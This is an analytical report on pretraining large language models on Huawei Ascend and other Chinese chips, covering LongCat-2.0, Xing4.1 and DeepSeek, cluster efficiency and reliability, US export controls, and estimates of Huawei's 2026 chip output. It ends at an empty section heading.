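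In its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company that trains large models, gave this reason for using deterministic computation. Deterministic computation is usually somewhat slower, because a chip may have to wait for a late number before adding the ones it already has.

### LongCat-2.0

Meituan trained its next model, the 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan did not name the chip, but 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) reports that it was Huawei's Ascend. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of this size would stop about once an hour.

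杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, lists three measures against interruptions: handling errors in Huawei's communication library HCCL, automatic recovery, and elastic scaling. Elastic scaling changes the number of chips during the run, so if a server fails, the run can drop the copy of the model that used it and continue with the rest until a replacement is ready. With 100 copies, this would slow training by about 1 per cent during the repair.

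Meituan also developed deterministic operators and checked that results agreed bit for bit. According to 数智前线, its engineers had to write these operators for attention, embeddings and experts, whereas Nvidia's users can usually get them ready-made. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's own account, reports that the system detects flipped bits, moves traffic away from faulty links, and stress-tests repaired links before using them again. The system also adds numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 numbers, this takes 10 rounding steps in a row instead of 1,023, and the order is always the same.

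Meituan says that the stability measures cut the average daily failure rate by more than 70 per cent. How good that is depends on the starting rate, but Meituan does not appear to have published the rate before or after the cut. If failures fell from 80 a day to 24, there would still be one an hour, and the checkpoint loss would be 13 per cent at 30 seconds per save. If they fell from 24 a day to 7, the loss would be about 7 per cent. It is also unclear whether the 70 per cent figure covers all faults or only those that stopped the run.

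Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card reports that pretraining took millions of accelerator-days, "with no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes". A rollback here most likely means returning to an older checkpoint after a numerical problem, so the statement doesn't rule out restarts after hardware failures. Llama 3's rate would imply about 470 interruptions per million accelerator-days. At its steady rate of about 1 trillion tokens a day, the run needed about 35 days for its 35 trillion tokens, and 数智前线 says that it took more than a month. If it took 40 days, the cluster lost the equivalent of roughly an eighth of that time to stoppages or slower running.

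Smaller Ascend runs offer little evidence on hardware reliability. *SLAI T-Rex* reports a run of 800 steps on eight servers without a skipped step, but at Llama 3's failure rate, 64 packages would together have only about one failure a month. The Shenzhen team also post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro for more than 1,500 steps without interruption, according to 赵 (2026), in *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？*. In the same article, an unnamed person in the industry says clusters of Chinese chips are not very stable in training.

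## Which large models have been trained on Huawei or other Chinese chips?

Huawei, China Telecom, Meituan and ByteDance all say they have pretrained language models on clusters of Chinese chips, though these clusters may be less stable than Nvidia's. Claims about "training on Chinese chips" can refer to either pretraining or post-training. In pretraining, a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, which usually takes most of the computing power. Post-training then adapts the model to instructions or particular tasks. Many other models use Chinese chips only for inference.

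Huawei counted more than 40 models trained natively on Ascend by September 2026, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). These are the main cases in which the stage is public:

| Model | Date | Work done on Chinese chips | Chips | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 | 2025 | attempted training | Ascend | *Financial Times* |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 2025 | training | about 6,000 Ascend | Huawei |
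| TeleChat3-MoE | 2025 | training | Ascend | China Telecom |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April to June 2026 | inference, and post-training by another team | at least 1,000 Ascend 910C for post-training | Shenzhen government |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | all training, and inference | more than 50,000, not named | Meituan |
| Xing4.1-Preview | November 2026 | all training | 8,192 Ascend 910C | China Telecom, Huawei |
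| Seed-OSS | disclosed December 2026 | pretraining | Chinese, not named | ByteDance |
| DeepSeek V5 | planned | training | Ascend | *STAR Market Daily* |

### DeepSeek's first attempt and V4

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but technical problems persisted, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend for inference. The report relied on unnamed sources. Huawei's engineers trained Pangu Ultra MoE on Ascend that same year, so the chip alone can't explain the failure. They knew the software far better than any customer, which may be why they succeeded.

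DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. According to AESOP Academy (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and the smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. Huawei announced the same day that its Ascend supernodes could run both models. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that V4-Pro relied on Chinese chips only for inference.

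Another team did the first known training of V4 on Ascend chips. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a research group including Huawei had post-trained all of V4-Pro's parameters on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. *SLAI T-Rex*, which appears to describe the same project, lists only the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on its title page.

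The institute's team adapted V4 to operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. They continued pretraining the model on material from this field, then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples. V4-Pro's average score on operations research tests rose from 70.16 to 77.33 per cent.

This work tested the software and the chips' memory, because every step still updates the whole model, but it was a much weaker test of whether they could sustain a long run. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the fine-tuning examples would total only 100 million tokens, while pretraining takes tens of trillions. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were still struggling with training. On 17 June, Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, wrote that nobody was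 known to have pretrained any of China's top models on Chinese chips.

### LongCat-2.0

Meituan released LongCat-2.0 thirteen days later. The company says it used Chinese chips to pretrain the model from scratch and for post-training and inference. LongCat-2.0 is almost exactly the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active on average. The active number varies between 33 and 56 billion because the model can send easy tokens to "zero-computation experts" that return them unchanged. Meituan's model card lists more than 35 trillion tokens of training text, while 杨 gives more than 30 trillion.

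Shen reports Meituan's claim that LongCat-2.0 is China's first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on domestic hardware. The claim is doubtful, since China Telecom says in *TeleChat to Xing4* that its TeleChat3-MoE family already reached more than a trillion parameters. Parameter count is a poor measure of a training run's size, because a lab can train a huge model on very little text. LongCat-2.0 appears to be the largest run on Chinese chips for which the developer has published the token count, daily training speed and approximate number of chips.

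### Which chip did Meituan use?

Meituan does not name the supplier of its hardware, which it calls "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work). But Shen notes that the company credited Huawei's HCCL library with making training more stable, which suggests that it used Huawei's Ascend chips.

The cluster's layout narrows the choice further. The technology site i-SCOOP reports that each supernode has up to 48 machines and that traffic between supernodes runs over RoCE. CloudMatrix 384 also has 48 servers and connects to other supernodes over RoCE. The xyzlabs article *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* also mentions network links of 200 gigabits per second and 64 GB of memory per die. CloudMatrix 384's scale-out bandwidth works out to exactly 200 gigabits per second for each of its 768 dies.

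Meituan doesn't seem to have used Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT, which has 96 GB of memory, because i-SCOOP says that Meituan's chips have less than 80 GB each. The Atlas 950 also didn't go on sale until September 2026, after LongCat-2.0's release. xyzlabs stresses that neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed which chip was used, but the clues together make the Ascend 910C very likely.

It is unclear whether Meituan's 50,000 accelerators are 910C packages or individual dies. BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* cites a paper on Meituan's training software that gives roughly 60 GB of memory per accelerator. A 910C package has 128 GB, or 64 GB for each of its two dies, so an accelerator in that paper is probably one die. If the 50,000 are also dies, Meituan used 25,000 packages, or about 65 full supernodes; if they are packages, it used about 130 supernodes.

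### LongCat-2.0's speed per accelerator

The standard formula gives the arithmetic for the whole run:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

杨 reports a steady speed of more than 1 trillion tokens a day. Dividing a day's arithmetic by its 86,400 seconds gives

6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion ÷ 86,400 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s,

or 67 TFLOP/s for each of 50,000 accelerators. A 910C die has a 16-bit peak of 0.39 PFLOP/s and a package has 0.78 PFLOP/s. The MFU was therefore about 17 per cent if Meituan counted dies and 9 per cent if it counted packages.

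The higher figure is more plausible. In Huawei's test of a 505-billion-parameter model on 384 packages, each package did 135 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, or about 67 per die. LongCat's training matched Huawei's speed if Meituan's accelerators are dies, but was only half as fast if they are packages.

xyzlabs lists an MFU of over 30 per cent among Meituan's results, but this conflicts with the other numbers. At 30 per cent, 50,000 dies would process about 1.75 trillion tokens a day and finish 35 trillion in 20 days, whereas the run took more than a month. The figure may really belong to the Shenzhen team, which reached 34 per cent when post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

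LongCat's MFU was 17 per cent, and the figure published for Pangu Ultra MoE was 30 per cent. Part of this gap is due to a difference in how they were calculated. The formula used here gives about 22 per cent for Pangu.

LongCat's larger cluster could explain some of the rest, since it had about eight times as many accelerators and so more hosts that could fall behind. Memory was probably a problem too. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 400 dies even without intermediate results. i-SCOOP reports that Meituan recomputed some of those results and moved data off the chips when memory ran out.

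Meituan also gave up some speed for accuracy. 杨 reports that its engineers used deterministic operators and raised the numerical precision of key parts of the model. The same cluster handled training and inference, so pretraining may not have used all 50,000 accelerators. If pretraining used 40,000 dies, its MFU was about 21 per cent.

Meituan says it raised MFU by a factor of 1.5 through better pipeline scheduling, memory use and control of the chips' cores. If MFU ended at 17 per cent, it would have started at about 11 per cent, close to the Shenzhen team's starting figure with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

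Supernodes increased the run's pretraining throughput by about 30 per cent, according to Tabbit's summary of Meituan's technical blog. Without that gain, the 35 days of training would have taken about 45. The gain is far smaller than the 2.75-fold gain in Huawei's simulation, but Huawei simulated supernodes of about 4,000 chips, while Meituan's had at most 384 packages. The baseline for Meituan's figure is unclear, so the figure is weaker evidence than a controlled test would provide.

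### How good is LongCat-2.0?

Meituan's model card compares LongCat-2.0 with five American models on ten benchmarks. LongCat is behind the best of them on every one, by 1.5 to 9.7 percentage points. Five of the results are:

| Benchmark | Task | LongCat-2.0 | Best American model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | changing code in real software projects | 59.5 | 69.2, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | working through a command line | 70.8 | 78.9, Claude Opus 4.8 |
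| BrowseComp | finding obscure facts online | 79.9 | 85.9, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| GPQA-diamond | advanced science questions | 88.9 | 94.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| IMO-AnswerBench | competition mathematics | 81.8 | 90.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Some launch coverage was more flattering because it left out the strongest rivals. 杨 correctly reported that LongCat beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, but the model card also lists Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which both scored higher. LongCat's results are close to Opus 4.6's, so in coding it was about two versions behind Anthropic's best model in the comparison.

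Meituan ran all of LongCat's tests itself and took many of the rival models' scores from their developers, so differences of a point or two may come from how each company set up the test. There is little independent evidence, but xyzlabs reports that developers generally rate LongCat close to Opus 4.6 on long tasks. In coding, they place it slightly above GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, but below GLM-5.2.

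Before the release, Meituan offered LongCat anonymously as "Owl Alpha" on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, where it processed about 10 trillion tokens a month. xyzlabs treats this as paid use and thinks it may be better evidence than a benchmark. But Tabbit describes Owl Alpha as a free model, and a free model can become popular without being the best. The heavy use still shows that developers found it good enough for real work.

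### Xing4.1

China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview had a smaller training run, but its hardware is not in doubt. The model has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. China Telecom published the technical report in November 2026 and formally launched the model on 4 December, according to 钛媒体's *中国电信发布星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview*. The company says it pretrained the model on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) reports that Huawei confirmed the number and said the cards were in Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs, also known as CloudMatrix 384.

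*TeleChat to Xing4* does not give the number of training tokens, so the total compute can only be estimated as a range. Each trillion tokens takes about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP. The run would have needed 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 15 trillion tokens, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ with LongCat's 35 trillion, which is about a third of LongCat's total compute.

China Telecom may also be counting each die as an NPU. In its test on 1,024 NPUs, engineers split the work into exactly 1,024 parts, and Huawei's software normally treats each die as a separate device. At LongCat's speed of 67 TFLOP/s per die, 8,192 dies would process a trillion tokens in a little over two days. Training on 15 trillion tokens would take about a month, and training on 35 trillion would take about two and a half months.

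In a live broadcast described by 量子位, the engineers said that the 910C initially delivered 60 per cent of the performance of Nvidia hardware with the same rated compute, and that tuning raised this to 93 per cent. These percentages are relative to Nvidia's performance, so if Nvidia's cluster had an MFU of 40 per cent, 93 per cent would correspond to an MFU of about 37 per cent. They also don't reflect the 910C's lower compute per chip. Matching the rated BF16 compute of one Blackwell GPU takes about three 910C packages.

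SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group, ranked Xing4.1-Preview third in both of its main tests of practical work in November 2026. 智东西 reports that Xing scored 96.2 on tasks for AI agents, 0.4 points behind the joint leaders, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. So many models scored close to 100 that this test barely distinguishes them. Scores differed more on the coding test, where Xing scored 73.3, 10 points more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash in fourth place.

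The coding result compares Xing with a model of almost exactly the same size, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other named rivals are also Chinese, and the joint leaders on agent tasks are also the "Flash" versions of their families. The rankings therefore support the claim that Xing is among the better Chinese models of its size, but they provide little evidence about how it compares with the strongest American models.

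China Telecom is now training a trillion-parameter version on Ascend chips, and has run into problems that it did not see with the 285-billion-parameter model. At one point the larger model had a lower loss than the smaller one but did worse in evaluations. According to 量子位, the engineers traced this to differences of around one per cent between the calculations in training and those in inference. The smaller model had tolerated such differences, but the larger one worked properly only after the engineers checked every layer and reduced the differences to less than one part in ten million.

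### Have China's strongest laboratories switched?

There is less evidence that China's leading laboratories pretrain on Chinese chips than that less prominent language-model developers such as Meituan and China Telecom do. On 3 November 2026, *STAR Market Daily* reported, citing several industry sources, that DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Ascend (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). A plan from unnamed sources is weak evidence, especially after DeepSeek's attempt in 2025.

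DeepSeek's engineers now know the hardware much better. 吕 (2026) reports in *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* that in late November they published sparse-attention software for the Ascend 950 that reaches about 98.5 per cent of the chip's peak when processing a prompt. This figure is for one operation in inference, and a whole training step can't come close to it.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, disclosed in December that it had pretrained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips and would use the experience for larger runs on the next generation. It did not name the chip. Seed-OSS is its series of open models, so the disclosure does not cover the models in its main products. Alibaba may have gone further, since its Qwen team was already training its next model on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip company, according to a 第一财经 headline of 19 November 2026. If so, Huawei is not the only Chinese supplier of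 chips for training large models.

The evidence suggests that the Kimi models, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, were not trained on Chinese chips. *SLAI T-Rex* lists Kimi's training system, along with those of DeepSeek and GLM-5, among those built around Nvidia's software or Google's TPUs. That description covers a system Moonshot had already published, so it does not establish which chips trained the later Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models. China Telecom writes in *TeleChat to Xing4* that most open models are still trained on GPU clusters.

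### A large model or a frontier model?

LongCat-2.0 is good evidence that a Chinese company can pretrain a very large, useful model on Chinese chips. But it was not a frontier model, because it did not match the best models of the time even in Meituan's own tests. Xing4.1 has not been compared with those models in the published rankings.

LongCat's training compute was also below the frontier. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times LongCat's total two years later.

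The same model trained on the same text should turn out about equally good on Ascend or Nvidia hardware, provided the chips calculate correctly. Slower chips can therefore contribute to the benchmark gap only indirectly, by limiting how large a model a laboratory can train, how much text it can use, and how many designs it can test first. Meituan's choice of data and training methods could explain the gap just as well.

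Good benchmark results are also weak evidence of frontier-scale pretraining, because a laboratory can improve a model quickly through distillation, or training it on the outputs of a stronger model. Zhu Wenjia, a manager of ByteDance's Seed team, said at a company presentation that adding several trillion tokens of such data in post-training could raise a model's abilities so fast that nobody could tell how good its pretraining had been. There is no evidence that Meituan or China Telecom did this, but the possibility is a reason to judge a training run by its tokens and FLOP as well as its scores.

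According to 吕, ByteDance's managers estimate that leading foreign laboratories may pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic. At 1 trillion tokens a day, Meituan's cluster would need more than six months to train a model of LongCat's size on that much text.

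## What do export restrictions limit, and how many chips are left?

Meituan could shorten such a run with a larger cluster, but the number of chips it can get depends on US export rules, Chinese import policy and Huawei's supply of parts. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules. It has changed its criteria for restricting chips several times since 2022, and for about a year they included the speed of a chip's links.

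### The 600 GB/s threshold

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to China. It applied only to chips that reached both a computing threshold of 4,800 and a link threshold of 600 GB/s. The computing figure, which BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so 1 PFLOP/s in a 16-bit format counts as 16,000. According to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the link threshold covered both directions and every connection except those to memory.

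Nvidia's A100 only just reached both thresholds. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the originals but had slower links:

| Chip | TPP | Links, both directions | Over the 2022 thresholds? | Over the 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | yes | yes |
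| H800 | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 GB/s | no | no |
| Ascend 910C, for comparison | 12,500 | 780 GB/s | yes | yes |

US rules don't stop Huawei from selling its own chips in China, so it could offer Chinese laboratories a chip with nearly twice the H800's link bandwidth and about four-fifths of its arithmetic speed.

### DeepSeek-V3 on capped links

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800s in 2024, in a little under two months. The run used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million GPU-hours, according to DeepSeek's technical report. That almost matches the earlier example of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and works out to 343 TFLOP/s per GPU. Megatron Core's developers later measured only 7 per cent higher throughput per GPU for the same model on H100s, whose links are more than twice as fast. Their figure probably also counts attention, and their software was newer, so the slower links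 seem to have reduced DeepSeek's training speed only slightly.

DeepSeek achieved this by training without tensor parallelism, the method that suffers most from slow links. By the earlier formula, with a hidden width of 8,192, a tensor-parallel group of eight H800s would spend 1.6 times as long on communication as on arithmetic in the forward pass, compared with 0.7 times for eight H100s. DeepSeek instead divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers.

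Its engineers also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, overlapped most of the communication with computation, and reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 cores for moving data. Traffic between servers used InfiniBand at 50 GB/s per GPU. The cap did not affect that network, because Nvidia had complied by slowing the links inside the server.

The cap made tensor parallelism inefficient, which would have hurt a large model without experts much more, but it did not prevent a skilled team from training a strong mixture-of-experts model. V3's cluster was small by frontier standards, so it is weak evidence about how much the cap would have reduced efficiency on 100,000 chips.

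### From link speed to density

BIS concluded that chips like the H800 could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the link threshold and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. A second category covers somewhat slower or less dense chips.

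The density threshold addresses the same substitution that Huawei is attempting. According to Mondaq, BIS wanted to stop customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, but the same density as the whole chip, 19. The pieces would escape the rule only if Nvidia cut the design into ten, which would bring each one's TPP just under 1,600.

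Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had slow arithmetic and fast links, the reverse of the H800. It had only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but kept its full link speed of 900 GB/s, so it suited inference better than training. In 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 too.

### Memory, tools and foundries

Other rules restrict what Huawei needs to make its own chips. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) tightened the agency's 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment. Epoch AI expects these controls to keep SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, at a 5-nanometre-class process or older until at least 2030. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several exposures, which takes longer and adds defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors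 into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process the Taiwanese foundry TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rule covers stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre, including those from South Korean factories that rely on American technology.

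Epoch AI reports that Huawei also got chips from TSMC, buying about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made such purchases harder by requiring foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they have grounds to conclude otherwise. A November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome this presumption.

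### Selling Nvidia chips to China in December 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, lets BIS consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s. Previously, BIS presumed it would refuse these licences. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, qualifies with a TPP of 15,800 and 4.8 TB/s. A Blackwell GPU exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 40,000 and 8 TB/s. The seller must report link speed, but the rule doesn't limit it. The US is therefore willing to consider sales of chips faster than any Huawei makes, with their links at full speed.

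The rule bars exports that would delay orders from American customers, and it caps combined shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number of units the seller ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that a 25 per cent tariff applies when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

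The Chinese government set its own limits. In July 2026 it told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). It was considering a total of fewer than 200,000. 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*, reports that buyers could use them only for training and had to run inference on Chinese chips. This restriction suggests that Chinese officials also think domestic chips are the poorest substitute in training.

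That same month, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Deliveries under Chinese import licences began in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US licence allowed up to about 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

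On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200s to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The licensing rule remains in force, so Nvidia could in principle resume sales.

### How wafers become accelerators

Restrictions on imports would matter less if Huawei could make as many chips as its customers wanted. Its output depends on how many good logic dies and how much suitable memory it can get. A foundry prints many copies of a die on each silicon wafer, and defects ruin some of them. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is

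yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area).

A larger die loses twice over, because fewer copies fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 per cent. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Applying this rate to Huawei's accelerators, and using the standard approximation for how many rectangular dies fit on a round wafer 300 millimetres across, gives the following:

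| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one compute die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies printed per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Packages per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |
| 16-bit peak of those packages | 5.5 PFLOP/s | 12 PFLOP/s |

Huawei's decision to make the 950's dies smaller therefore looks sensible, even though it left each package slower than the 910C in 16-bit formats. A wafer produces about three and a half times as many 950 packages as 910C packages, with more than twice the total compute. The table is only an illustration, because SMIC's real yields are secret and a chipmaker can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged cores.

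Each package also needs HBM. A 910C has 128 GB, or eight stacks of 16 GB, and the 96 GB version of the 950DT has four stacks of 24 GB. Memory makers lose some stacks in production, because each one joins several thin memory dies and a single bad die or connection can spoil the whole stack. Assembling the package causes further losses. Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails at this stage, wasting the good dies and memory in it.

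Production time also reduces the yearly count. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator, so new capacity that opens in December produces no Ascend chips until the following May.

### The stockpile that supplied 2024 and 2025

Most of the early Ascend production used foreign parts. In 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had a stock of more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. It also put Huawei's Ascend shipments at 507,000 units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Chinese companies had also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls began. The dies were enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, and the memory was enough for slightly more, 1.6 million.

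SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, after which SMIC would be able to supply enough of its own. It estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and said Ascend production would need at most 20,000. It also said those 20,000 wafers would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". Even without defects, they would hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, so that figure probably covers more than a month.

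The logic dies for 2026 seem to need only a small part of that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s of both versions this year. At 25 chips per wafer, that takes about 3,500 wafers a month, or 6 per cent of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected for SMIC. If the yield were a third as high, the share would still be below a fifth. SMIC also has to supply phone chips and other Chinese designers, but Huawei is much more likely to run out of memory before it runs out of logic dies.

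### How many chips will Huawei make in 2026?

Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million units, nearly double its 2025 figure of 800,000. Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory can support, and measures their compute in H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's rated speed by an H100's. It uses FP8 ratings for the 950 and 16-bit ratings for the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100 equivalents |
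|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate for the 910C starts with the stockpile and assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 166 million GB. Production up to the end of 2025 used about 122 million GB, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million GB is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after similar losses. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because smuggled HBM covered part of 2025 production and left more of the stockpile for 2026.

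The smuggling estimates are the least certain. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung memory, treated unusually high sales as smuggled HBM, and converted the value of those sales into gigabytes at $15 each. It calls the result highly speculative. The figure for the 950PR, which accounts for half of all units, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

Other estimates differ partly because they count different things. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. At two dies per package, 1.6 million dies make only 800,000 packages, well below Epoch AI's 1.5 million. Bloomberg's sources may have expected fewer 950PRs, which don't need HBM.

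Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both numbers depend at least partly on Huawei's own plans.

US officials have given lower figures. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of what SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimated. His figure was for production capacity, so it may exclude chips made with stockpiled TSMC dies. If so, the estimates could all be roughly right.

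Analysts disagree less about how Huawei compares with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By that measure, Huawei's output would be 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges. In December 2025, Chris McGuire estimated the share at about 4 per cent in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

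### Which of these chips can train a model?

Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts in inference, which depends less on memory bandwidth than generating text does. It uses the same compute die as the 950DT, but its memory delivers 1.6 TB/s, compared with the 950DT's 4 TB/s. Excluding the 950PR reduces Huawei's total output for 2026 to 750,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100 equivalents.

A laboratory could probably still use the 950PR for some training. To stay busy, its matrix units need about 625 FP8 operations per byte read from memory, close to the H100's 590, so matrices of roughly the same size should be enough. But work limited by memory bandwidth, which already takes much of the time on Ascend chips, would run at only 40 per cent of the 950DT's speed, which would lower MFU. No large training run on the 950PR appears to be public.

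### Do Huawei's deployment claims fit the estimates?

Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 CloudMatrix 384 supernodes, which would contain at least 384,000 Ascend 910C packages. The claim is plausible, because Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei made about 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025 and will make another 430,000 in 2026. Together, 1,000 supernodes have a 16-bit peak of 300 EFLOP/s, slightly less than the 330 EFLOP/s of Amazon's Project Rainier alone. Huawei's machines also belong to many customers, who use them for inference as well as training.

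The 256,000-card Ascend 950 cluster that Huawei was deploying in September 2026 is harder to reconcile with the estimates. If every card were a 950DT, the training version, the cluster would use 80 per cent of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects for the whole year. Epoch AI also thinks its mass production only began in the second half of the year. The cluster may therefore contain many 950PRs, or Huawei may still have been filling it. The planned cluster of 524,288 chips would need more than a year and a half of 950DT production at the 2026 rate.

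### Chinese HBM after 2026

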